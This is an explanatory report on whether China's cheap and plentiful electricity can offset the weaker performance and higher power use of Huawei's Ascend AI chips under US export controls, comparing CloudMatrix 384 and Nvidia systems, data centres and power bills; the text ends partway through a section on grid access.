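# Does cheap Chinese electricity offset weaker domestic AI chips such as Huawei's Ascend?

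## What the question means and which quantities decide it

Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, designs the Ascend AI chips, China's main alternative to those of the American market leader, Nvidia. US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, along with the machines Chinese factories would need to make equally good ones. As a result, an Ascend chip does fewer calculations per second than its Nvidia rival and uses more electricity for each one. Huawei makes up some of the difference by wiring many Ascends into one large system. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 chips, while Nvidia's comparable rack holds 72.

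Such systems need a lot of power, which China has in abundance. Zheng (2026), in *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race*, cites industry-body figures that put Chinese electricity consumption at more than double the American level, and Chinese data centres pay low prices. This has led to the idea that cheap electricity could offset weaker chips. Whether it can depends on what "offset" means and on whether chips or power run out first.

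### Chips, dies and memory

An AI chip is a processor that carries out enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Training an AI model and running it for users both consist mainly of this arithmetic. As the research group Epoch AI points out, "chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the whole package that a customer buys. Inside the package, logic dies do the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds the data and feeds it to them. HBM is a stack of memory dies that sits right beside the logic dies and connects to them through thousands of short wires. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies in one package.

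Memory matters because arithmetic units sit idle when data arrives late. When a chatbot writes an answer, the hardware has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and memory speed often limits how fast it can write. Slower memory hurts less when the chip is reading the user's prompt, because it does more arithmetic for each byte it fetches. Huawei sells its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, in two versions, one for each job. The 950PR, for reading prompts, has slower memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity, and the 950DT, for writing answers, has high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI attributes the split to a shortage of HBM.

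To add up chips of different strength, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) with the same peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI does the conversion with "total processing performance", a measure from the US export rules that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. The Ascend 950 reaches 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 8,000 in either format. That is about half an H100's, so a million Ascend 950s count as roughly half a million H100-equivalents. Comparing one chip's 4-bit speed with another's 8-bit speed would create a false gap of about twofold, so comparisons of raw speed must use the same number format.

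The unit measures only peak speed. Memory, software quality and the links between chips also affect the performance a buyer gets.

### What the export controls deny China

U.S. export controls cover several points along the supply chain, beginning with finished chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, dates the main ban to October 2022, when the United States barred exports to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100 of 2020. Nvidia then designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, and regulators tightened the limits in 2023 to cover some of those too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

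The United States has since relaxed its export policy for chips somewhat behind the frontier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of applications to sell chips to China if their total processing performance is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is under both limits. Officials presume they will refuse applications for anything stronger.

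Washington has approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but not many have reached Chinese data centres. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story from November, reports that several big Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding permission to import them. Nvidia has now stopped shipping them. An H200 has about the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so by that measure the Hong Kong stock equals roughly two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Part of China's chip shortage therefore results from Beijing's policy of weaning its companies off American technology.

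Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes a US rule of November 2026 that requires overseas data centres with Chinese customers to identify their end users. Cheap Chinese electricity does not help with these rented chips, because a data centre in Malaysia, for example, does not run on Chinese power.

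Since 2020, US rules have covered any firm that uses American technology to make chips for Huawei. This cut off Huawei's legal access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and left Huawei dependent on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. SMIC cannot buy the best lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Printing the finest patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has barred their export to China since 2019.

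SMIC relies on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. It exposes a chip's most critical layers two to four times to draw finer lines than a single exposure could, a technique known as multi-patterning. Each extra pass takes more machine time and adds another chance of a defect. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields (the share of dies that work) as low as 20 percent.

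The United States restricted memory last, adding HBM itself to its export controls in December 2024. Huawei has since drawn on stockpiles, smuggled HBM and the first output of Chinese memory makers.

All of these barriers could change. Members of Congress have proposed the MATCH Act, which would stop the sale and servicing of many DUV machines as well. The Dutch prime minister called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). China is also trying to build its own EUV machines. Business Standard (2026), citing Reuters, reports that scientists in Shenzhen had a prototype by December 2025, with precision optics still a major obstacle. Epoch AI does not expect such efforts to succeed before 2030.

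### Why an older process uses more electricity

Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process with a length, such as 7 or 3 nanometres. The length no longer matches the size of any part of the chip, but a smaller number still means smaller, more tightly packed transistors.

A transistor is a switch, and each flip moves a little electric charge. The energy this takes grows with the capacitance of the transistor and its wiring (how much charge they hold at a given voltage) and with the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors and shorter wires have less capacitance and can often run at a lower voltage, so each flip takes less energy. One multiplication flips many transistors, so these savings add up across the chip.

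AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Process Technology* lists the power savings TSMC advertises. The 5-nanometre process uses 30 percent less power than the 7-nanometre one, and the 3-nanometre process uses 25 to 30 percent less than the 5-nanometre one. TSMC now puts that second saving at over 30 percent for an improved 3-nanometre version. By AnandTech's figures, the same circuit at the same speed needs about twice as much electricity at 7 nanometres as at 3 (0.70 × 0.70 to 0.75 = 0.49 to 0.53).

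That is close to the comparison that matters here, since Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin generation, are made on a 3-nanometre TSMC process and SMIC's best process in mass production is in the 7-nanometre class. The factor of two is only a rough guide, because the figures are for TSMC's processes, not SMIC's, and leave out chip design, memory and the network between chips, which also affect the power draw of a finished system.

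### Two ceilings on usable computing

How much computing a country can use depends on five quantities. Let *N* be the number of AI chips it has, *s* the peak speed of each, *P* the power available to the computing equipment after cooling and other overhead, *e* the peak speed that the equipment delivers per watt, and *u* the share of peak speed that software achieves on real work. Then

usable computing = *u* × the smaller of (*N* × *s*) and (*P* × *e*)

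The first product, the chip ceiling, is the computing a country could do if all its chips had power. McGuire and Epoch AI both estimate Chinese and American output this way, multiplying the number of chips by the speed per chip. The second product, the power ceiling, is the computing that the available electricity could support if chips were unlimited. A country can run only as many chips as it owns or as many as it can power, whichever is fewer.

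In this example with invented numbers, country A's weak chips each have a peak speed of 1 unit and draw 1 kilowatt. Country B's chips are five times as fast and draw 2 kilowatts, so they deliver 2.5 units per kilowatt at peak. In both countries, software achieves half of peak speed.

| Case | Chip ceiling (million units) | Power ceiling (million units) | What runs out first | Usable computing (million units) |
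|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 million chips, 3 gigawatts | 1.0 | 3.0 | Chips | 0.5 |
| A: 1 million chips, 6 gigawatts | 1.0 | 6.0 | Chips | 0.5 |
| A: 4 million chips, 3 gigawatts | 4.0 | 3.0 | Power | 1.5 |
| B: 1 million chips, 1 gigawatt | 5.0 | 2.5 | Power | 1.25 |
| B: 1 million chips, 2 gigawatts | 5.0 | 5.0 | Both together | 2.5 |

Extra power increases a country's computing only if power, rather than the supply of chips, is what limits it. Doubling the power supply would double country B's computing but add nothing to country A's, which is limited by its million chips.

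The table also shows that Country A, with a million chips and 3 gigawatts, could see its performance per watt fall by two-thirds before it lost any computing capacity. Until then, inefficiency only costs it money. If its factories made four million chips, the same inefficiency would limit its computing capacity.

In practice the five quantities are not quite independent, because an operator with ample power can choose designs that one short of power would reject. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) makes this point about Huawei's decision to link hundreds of chips with optical connections that use a lot of power. A larger, better-connected system can handle some jobs more efficiently, which raises *u*. Abundant electricity can therefore make up for a little of what the chips lack, but it cannot increase the supply of logic dies or memory.

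Software has its own term in the relation because its effect can be very large. Epoch AI notes that the choice of program for running a model can change its speed more than tenfold on identical hardware. Huawei's software platform, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. For that job *u* was effectively zero, so more electricity would not have helped.

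### Three senses of "offset"

The question of whether cheap power offsets weak chips may be about money. In that case, the Chinese power bill divided by the American one equals the ratio of electricity used per operation times the ratio of electricity prices. If a Chinese system used three times as much electricity for the same work and its operator paid a third of the American price, the two bills would be equal. At any lower price, the Chinese operator would pay less.

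The question may instead be about supply. A low price doesn't help a data centre that cannot get a grid connection, and the extra power has to be available where the chips are. The test is then whether China has enough power to run every chip it owns.

The most demanding sense is total capacity, meaning whether China can field as much usable computing as the United States. Offsetting the export controls would require this, because the controls are meant to limit China's total. Country A shows that the answer can differ greatly from one sense to another. It can pay its bill if electricity is cheap enough, and its 3 gigawatts are more than its million chips need. But it still has less than half the usable computing of country B, which has only a third as much power.

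### Who holds what

Patel and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in April 2025 that China has "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". They considered Huawei's higher power consumption a real deficiency, but not a limiting factor in China.

Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University whom Zheng quotes in the state-run *China Daily*, goes further. He describes China's energy expansion as intended to offset the American chip controls, and thinks cheap power may provide a critical workaround. This is a claim about capacity, and it holds only if the power ceiling is lower than the chip ceiling, or if power can substitute for chips in some other way. Lin's argument, as Zheng reports it, includes no estimate of how many chips China will have.

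Epoch AI and McGuire argue that chip supply keeps China far behind, and Epoch AI names HBM as the tightest constraint for now. McGuire, who wants the controls to stay, grants that China equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation. So both sides agree that China has abundant power, but they disagree about how much it can help a country short of chips.

The American Enterprise Institute, however, expects the shortage of logic dies to ease because it thinks China's existing DUV machines can print millions of them. If memory supply kept up, China would then resemble country A with four million chips, and its spare electricity would start to add computing capacity.

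## How CloudMatrix 384 trades electricity for computing speed

How much computing China's spare electricity could support depends on how much of it an Ascend system needs for a given amount of work. CloudMatrix 384 is the best-documented case. It is usually compared with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that Nvidia was selling when Huawei introduced its system. An Ascend 910C is about a third as fast as a Blackwell chip, but CloudMatrix 384 has more than five times as many chips, so on paper it is about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's rack. It draws almost four times as much power.

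### Sixteen racks joined by light

Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the system's layout in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. They work at Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that runs AI models for customers. Each server, or node, contains eight Ascend 910Cs, four general-purpose processors and seven switch chips that direct traffic. Twelve racks hold 48 nodes. Four more racks hold only switches, which carry all traffic between nodes on the main network.

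The main network is non-blocking, meaning that every chip can send data at full speed at the same time. A chip loses less than 3 percent of its bandwidth when it exchanges data with a chip in another node rather than one in the same node. This suits models such as DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 "experts" (separate blocks of parameters) in each of its main layers and uses only eight of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). CloudMatrix 384 has enough dies to give each expert its own, which makes the work fast only if tokens can move between dies without delay.

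Such a network uses a lot of power because its links are long. Copper cables carry very fast signals only a metre or two, which is enough for the 72 chips in Nvidia's single rack. Links across 16 racks need optical fibre, with a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals to light and back. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 transceivers, each rated at 400 gigabits per second. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the rating as 800, but 400 fits the rest of the design better. Each chip can send 2,800 gigabits per second, which takes seven 400-gigabit transceivers at its own end and seven at the switch, for the total of 14 per chip that Patel and colleagues give. They describe a system with no copper links, while Epoch AI describes copper within each rack and fibre between racks.

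According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia announced a similar optical system of 256 H100s in 2022 but never produced it, because its many transceivers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

Optics probably account for a minority of Huawei's extra power use, though. If each transceiver drew 10 watts, all 6,912 would use 69 kilowatts, about an eighth of the system's total. Without them, CloudMatrix 384 would still use twice as much power per operation as Nvidia's rack. Most of the difference must come from the chips and the equipment around them. The 910C is made on a 7-nanometre-class process, and Blackwell on a refined version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process. TSMC advertised a 30 percent power saving between those generations, which would explain about a 1.4-fold difference in power per operation. Chip design and Huawei's older memory could account for much of the rest.

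### The power penalty

Tom's Hardware reproduces SemiAnalysis's comparison of the two systems. The table below adds the power per chip, which is the system's total power divided by the number of chips.

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 times |
| Peak speed, BF16 | 180 petaflops | 300 petaflops | 1.7 times |
| Memory capacity (HBM) | 13.8 terabytes | 49.2 terabytes | 3.6 times |
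| Memory bandwidth | 576 terabytes per second | 1,229 terabytes per second | 2.1 times |
| System power | 145 kilowatts | 559 kilowatts | 3.9 times |
| Power per chip | 2.0 kilowatts | 1.5 kilowatts | 0.7 times |
| Power per teraflop | 0.81 watts | 1.87 watts | 2.3 times |
| Power per terabyte per second | 252 watts | 455 watts | 1.8 times |
| Power per terabyte of memory | 10.5 kilowatts | 11.4 kilowatts | 1.1 times |

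SemiAnalysis's penalty per operation also appears as 2.5 and 2.6, because the power estimates vary while the speeds stay the same. In the table, Huawei's system draws 3.9 times as much power for 1.7 times the speed, which gives 2.3. The text of the SemiAnalysis article uses a power ratio of 4.1, which gives 2.5. Its subtitle has 2.6, which would need a ratio of about 4.3. These differences are too small to change any conclusion about China's electricity.

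The electricity penalty is lower for memory because the Ascend 910C is closer to a Blackwell chip in memory than in arithmetic. It has 31 percent of the Blackwell chip's BF16 speed but 40 percent of its memory bandwidth and 67 percent of its memory capacity. Generating a chatbot's answers depends heavily on memory bandwidth, so the bandwidth penalty of 1.8 is a better guide for that job than the arithmetic penalty of 2.3.

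Number formats can raise the penalty. Both chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit format BF16, so switching both to 8 bits leaves the penalty almost unchanged. But the 910C's 8-bit mode handles only integers (INT8), while Blackwell also handles the floating-point format FP8. The 910C has to run a job that needs FP8 at its 16-bit speed, which doubles the penalty to about 4.6. Blackwell doubles its speed again in the 4-bit format FP4, which the 910C lacks. The penalty is therefore also about 4.6 for a model that runs well in FP4 on Nvidia's chips and in INT8 on Huawei's.

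### What the system achieves on real models

Zuo and colleagues measured how fast CloudMatrix 384 runs DeepSeek-R1, which they converted to INT8 with almost no loss of accuracy on 16 benchmarks. They compared their results with published ones for Nvidia's H100 and H800, a version of the H100 made for China.

| | Reading prompts: tokens per second per chip | Per teraflop | Writing answers: tokens per second per chip | Per teraflop |
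|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C in CloudMatrix 384 | 5,655 | 3.76 | 1,943 | 1.29 |
| Nvidia H100 | 6,288 | 3.18 | 2,172 | 1.10 |
| Nvidia H800 | 7,839 | 3.96 | 2,325 | 1.17 |

Each Ascend was slower than either Nvidia chip, but per teraflop of peak 8-bit speed, it beat the H100 at reading prompts and writing answers, and the H800 at writing answers. Zuo and colleagues also report 6,688 tokens per second for reading prompts, or 4.45 per teraflop, but that figure assumes work is spread perfectly evenly across the experts. Cutting the time allowed per token from 50 to 15 milliseconds, to give users quicker answers, sharply reduced output to 538 tokens per second per chip.

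The results cover speed and accuracy but not electricity use, and they do not include Blackwell. If each chip draws 1.46 kilowatts, as SemiAnalysis estimates, and generates 1,943 tokens per second, each token of an answer takes roughly 0.75 joules.

Huawei's own engineers obtained these results, and outsiders have had more trouble. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascends is the best-known case. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes in more detail how two large models ran on one server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. Yu had to make twelve changes to the source code of the software that runs models on Ascends, and turned off several speed optimizations that caused errors. The chips still crashed occasionally under load, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Output peaked at about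 four simultaneous streams of requests and fell with six or more.

Both models eventually worked correctly. Yu had picked unusually demanding ones, and a test on one server cannot show how a 384-chip system behaves. Still, Yu's experience is consistent with Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, which describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented.

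Poor software wastes electricity as well as time, because chips keep drawing power while they wait. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, for six weeks after DeepSeek released its V4 model. Better software raised output from 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt to nearly 500,000 on the same hardware. That gain of about 1.7 times is not much smaller than CloudMatrix 384's hardware penalty in power efficiency.

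Huawei's software is catching up with Nvidia's. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's software ran them well from the first day. Shan and colleagues found that in April 2026 Huawei's software also ran V4 well from the first day, while that of AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, struggled. Chips were still in short supply, however. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek expected limited capacity until Huawei's new Ascend 950PR systems shipped in quantity.

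Domestic chips can now also handle large training runs. The Chinese delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, infers from the chips' limited memory that they were probably Ascend 910Bs, the 910C's predecessor, or something similar. Ascends are still less suited to training than to answering users, because training needs more arithmetic and constant synchronisation across the whole cluster. In Cunningham's hardware model, a GB300, an upgraded Blackwell chip, has eight to ten times the training output of a 910C. At the power per chip in the table above, the 910C would need roughly six to seven times as much electricity for the same training. If that is right, the ratio of 2.3 from the specifications greatly understates the extra electricity needed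 for training.

Direct measurements of an Ascend chip's power use are scarce. *NeutronSparse* (2026) reports that a 910B averaged 148 watts over ten seconds of multiplying matrices of mostly zeros, while a graphics chip running a competing program averaged 166 watts. These measurements cover one operation on individual chips, so they don't show how much power a full system needs to train or run a model.

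### Two data centres compared

Whole sites show a similar gap. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power (the power for computing equipment, without cooling), or 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists about 1,112,000 H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts for SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee, or 1,175 per megawatt. The American site gets about 2.5 times as much peak speed from each megawatt.

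This does not independently confirm SemiAnalysis's figure. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch AI estimated the number of chips. Epoch AI's researchers counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much computing equipment the buildings could hold. They then assumed that each building was filled with the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.

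The chip count therefore depends on the assumed power per chip. Epoch AI's totals work out to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, almost exactly SemiAnalysis's figure for CloudMatrix 384, so similar assumptions produce a similar ratio. Cottier and Bye give a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for the site.

The evidence for Colossus 2 is firmer. SpaceX's stock-market filing lists 110,000 GB200 chips with about 210 megawatts of power, 110,000 GB300 chips with 220 megawatts, and an expansion of at least 220,000 chips. Epoch AI checked these figures against the site's cooling equipment and gas turbines.

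Based on Epoch AI's figures, matching Colossus 2 would take about 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs and 2.3 gigawatts of power. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of these chips by the end of March 2026.

### Where the gap is heading

Huawei's newer chip does not clearly narrow the gap. Epoch AI expects a building under construction at Horinger to open in early 2028 with Ascend 950DTs, adding about 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts. That is 274 H100-equivalents per megawatt, well below the campus's current 476.

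Part of the drop comes from the 950DT's lower peak speed. It counts as about half an H100, compared with 0.76 for the 910C. Huawei shrank the two logic dies from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI also appears to assume more power per chip in its projection. It expects the building to have room for 100,000 chips and to be 76 percent full. If the 135 megawatts are for those 76,000 chips, each accounts for about 1.8 kilowatts, compared with 1.5 for the chips there now.

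Measuring performance in H100-equivalents leaves out the 950DT's main improvements. The chip has 25 percent more memory bandwidth than the 910C, and it can calculate in FP8 and FP4. Storing a parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the data the chip has to fetch. Cunningham estimates that a 950DT uses about a third as much energy per token as a 910C when running models for users, which would be about the same as a GB300.

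That estimate is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's projection. In Cunningham's model, a GB300 produces about three times as many tokens per second as a 950DT, so the 950DT would have to draw a third as much power to use the same energy per token. A Blackwell chip at Colossus 2 accounts for about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power, which would limit the 950DT to about 0.7 kilowatts. At the 1.8 kilowatts implied for Horinger, the 950DT would use about two and a half times as much electricity per token as the GB300. Glenn K. Lockwood, who keeps a technical summary of Huawei's chips, lists a card with a slower version of the 950PR at under 600 watts, but a card's rating excludes the processors, switches and optics that a large system also has to power. Parity with Nvidia is still a modelling result, because no one has metered a full Ascend 950 system.

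Huawei is also making its systems much larger. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, joins 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets. They cover about 1,000 square metres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster touting 1 FP4 ZettaFLOPS performance*. Huawei cannot build a non-blocking network of that size. Epoch AI describes a network that joins 64 chips into a rack, 16 racks into a group, and eight groups into the full system. Neighbouring chips have fast links, but data for a distant chip crosses shared links that can become congested. Huawei advertises one terabyte per second, which is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, but the data may reach its destination more slowly. Software has to keep most traffic local, or the chips will use electricity while they wait for data.

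Better optics may save some power. Lockwood reports that the Atlas 960E, a 4,096-chip system based on Huawei's next chip, replaces 48,000 separate optical modules with 5,500 units mounted close to the chips. Electrical signals then travel a shorter distance before they are converted to light, which generally saves energy.

Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, according to Epoch AI. If that held for all work, a site full of Rubin chips would widen the 2.5-fold gap between Colossus 2 and today's Horinger to more than 13-fold. The real gain will probably be smaller for most jobs, because such claims combine the gains from new number formats, faster networks and better software on work that suits them. The move from TSMC's 5-nanometre process to its 3-nanometre one accounts for a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4. Nvidia's *Why Performance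 per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* similarly claims up to 25 times more performance per watt for the GB300 than for the H100's generation, although peak 8-bit speed per chip rose only about 2.5-fold.

Huawei has less to gain from its manufacturing process. It plans to quadruple speed per chip between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in 2028, but Epoch AI expects transistor density to rise by only about 20 percent. Most of the extra speed would have to come from putting more silicon in each package, which also increases power use.

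## What cheap and plentiful power can and cannot pay for

If Chinese chips use 2.5 times as much electricity as American chips for the same computation, the power bills match only when electricity in China costs 40% of the American price.

American industrial customers paid an average of 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in August 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). Dividing by 2.5 gives a break-even price of 3.9 cents. Commercial customers, among whom the agency counts most data centres, paid an average of 14.47 cents, which gives a break-even price of 5.8 cents. A very large data centre can usually negotiate a price closer to the industrial rate.

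Chinese electricity prices depend on where the data centre is. Chen (2026), in *“Token工厂”，为何是甘肃庆阳？*, reports that a China Mobile site in Qingyang, an inland city in Gansu province, pays 0.398 yuan per kilowatt-hour delivered (5.7 cents at seven yuan to the dollar). Zhao, Fan and Han, in *China’s AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*, report that a new solar and wind project in Zhongwei, in neighbouring Ningxia, should bring the price there down to 0.36 yuan (5.1 cents). Chen puts eastern prices 0.2 to 0.3 yuan higher than Qingyang's, which makes them 8.5 to 10 cents. That is about the same as the American industrial rate, so China's price advantage is mostly inland.

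### Half-price power for domestic chips

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips. Beijing had stopped Chinese technology companies from buying certain Nvidia chips, and several had complained to officials about the cost of running the replacements. Harici's *China offers deep energy subsidies to boost domestic AI chip industry*, citing the newspaper, says that Chinese chips needed 30 to 50 percent more electricity per token than Nvidia's H20 and that the subsidies cut the price of power to about 0.4 yuan. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) notes a Reuters report from the same week that China had banned foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres.

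A one-third cut in the price of electricity offsets a 50 percent increase in consumption. A data centre whose domestic chips used 50 percent more power than H20s, and which received the full 50 percent price cut, would have paid a quarter less for power than if it had run H20s at the old price.

The comparison with the H20 favors Huawei's chips, though. Nvidia designed the H20 for China by cutting the H100's arithmetic speed by about 85 percent to satisfy the export rules, while keeping its memory fast. It also belongs to the generation before Blackwell. The 30 to 50 percent figure is per token, a measure that depends heavily on memory speed, where Huawei's chips are relatively strong. The 2.5-fold penalty is based on peak arithmetic and a comparison with a newer, unrestricted chip.

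Local governments continued to support computing in 2026, but it is unclear whether the 50 percent cuts continued. Zhang and Xu (2026) describe computing subsidies and rewards for electricity use in Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province, under a plan that runs to 2028. Lian (2026) reports that Hohhot, the Inner Mongolian city that includes Huawei's Horinger campus, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million for vouchers that customers can spend on computing. At full load and 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the equipment at Horinger alone would use about 600 million yuan of electricity a year, far more than the city sets aside.

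### The yearly bill for one H100-equivalent

Epoch AI's figures work out to 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for the Ascend chips at Horinger and 0.85 for the Blackwell chips at Colossus 2. The table below adds 20 percent for cooling and other overhead and assumes that the chips run at full power all year.

| Chips and location | Price per kilowatt-hour | Electricity per year | Bill per year |
|---|---|---|---|
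| Blackwell, US industrial rate | 9.64 cents | 8,950 kWh | $860 |
| Blackwell, US commercial rate | 14.47 cents | 8,950 kWh | $1,290 |
| Ascend, Qingyang | 5.7 cents | 22,080 kWh | $1,260 |
| Ascend, eastern China | 9.3 cents | 22,080 kWh | $2,050 |
| Ascend, half the Qingyang price | 2.85 cents | 22,080 kWh | $630 |

At Qingyang's price, the Ascend operator pays almost 50 percent more for electricity than an American company on the industrial rate, and about the same as one on the commercial rate. The 20 percent overhead used here is the default for big cloud companies in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Its default for other operators, 40 percent, would raise the Qingyang bill to about $1,470.

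An earlier calculation came out much the same. Rui Ma, in *AI’s Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, published a translated analysis by Weijin Research that combined CloudMatrix 384's penalty of 2.3 with prices of 5.6 and 9.1 cents. The Chinese cost per operation was about 140 percent of the American one. (One passage calls this "140% more electricity", which is a slip.)

The break-even power price depends heavily on the type of work. For jobs limited by memory bandwidth, the penalty is about 1.8 and the break-even price is 5.4 cents. Inland China is already at or near that price. For training, Cunningham's model implied a penalty of six or seven, which lowers the break-even price to about 1.5 cents. *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, puts even the cheapest solar projects in western China well above that, at 0.19 yuan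 (2.7 cents). If Nvidia's claimed gain for Rubin held for all work, the break-even price would drop below one cent.

### Why free electricity would not be enough

All these bills are small next to the price of the chips. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT, which has no authoritative price yet, and roughly $40,000 for a B300, Nvidia's upgraded Blackwell chip. A 950DT counts as about 0.5 H100s and a Blackwell chip as about 2.5, so one H100-equivalent costs about $40,000 in Huawei chips and $16,000 in Nvidia chips.

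Even if Chinese data centres got free electricity, the Huawei buyer would save only the $860 a year that the American operator pays for power. At that rate, recovering the extra $24,000 spent at the start would take 28 years, and AI chips are usually obsolete in about five. The price gap is even wider, at 3.4 times, when measured by 4-bit speed.

Epoch AI notes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's B300 may offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, since the B300 has twice the bandwidth at twice the price. Any difference in the cost of bandwidth would then come from electricity. If a 950DT accounts for 1.8 kilowatts, as Epoch AI's projection for Horinger seems to imply, and a B300 for 2.1, the Huawei chips need about 1.7 times as much power for the same bandwidth. The American industrial electricity rate is about 1.7 times Qingyang's, so the power bills would be about equal too, although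 real output depends on more than bandwidth.

If Nvidia's GB300 produces three times as many tokens as Huawei's 950DT, as in Cunningham's model, hardware and electricity would each cost about 50 percent more per token on the 950DT.

Electricity does not yet appear to drive the price of using AI models. Xie (2026), in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, argues that it does, and that companies will compete on price because models are becoming interchangeable. But a million tokens takes 0.1 to 0.3 kilowatt-hours, according to a power-grid researcher in Caixin Global's *Expert Calls for Electricity-Computing Integration to Build China’s AI Edge* (2026), which fits the estimate of 0.75 joules per token for CloudMatrix 384. At Qingyang's price, that electricity costs 0.6 to 1.7 cents. Tian and Jiang, in *When power meets computing*, report that DeepSeek charges about 42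 cents per million tokens and comparable models cost roughly $15. They credit cheap power with part of DeepSeek's price advantage, but paying the American industrial rate would add only about a cent.

Chen puts electricity at 60 percent of data-centre spending, and Tian and Jiang put it at over half of operating costs. Such shares make sense for an operator whose tenants supply their own chips. For an owner who buys $40,000 of Ascend 950DT chips and writes them off over five years, electricity at Qingyang's price would be only about a fifth of the combined cost of chips and power.

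### The "electron gap"

Getting power at all can matter more than its price. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. At the industrial rate, 100 megawatts of continuous power costs about $84 million a year, so the delay costs about as much as six years of electricity.

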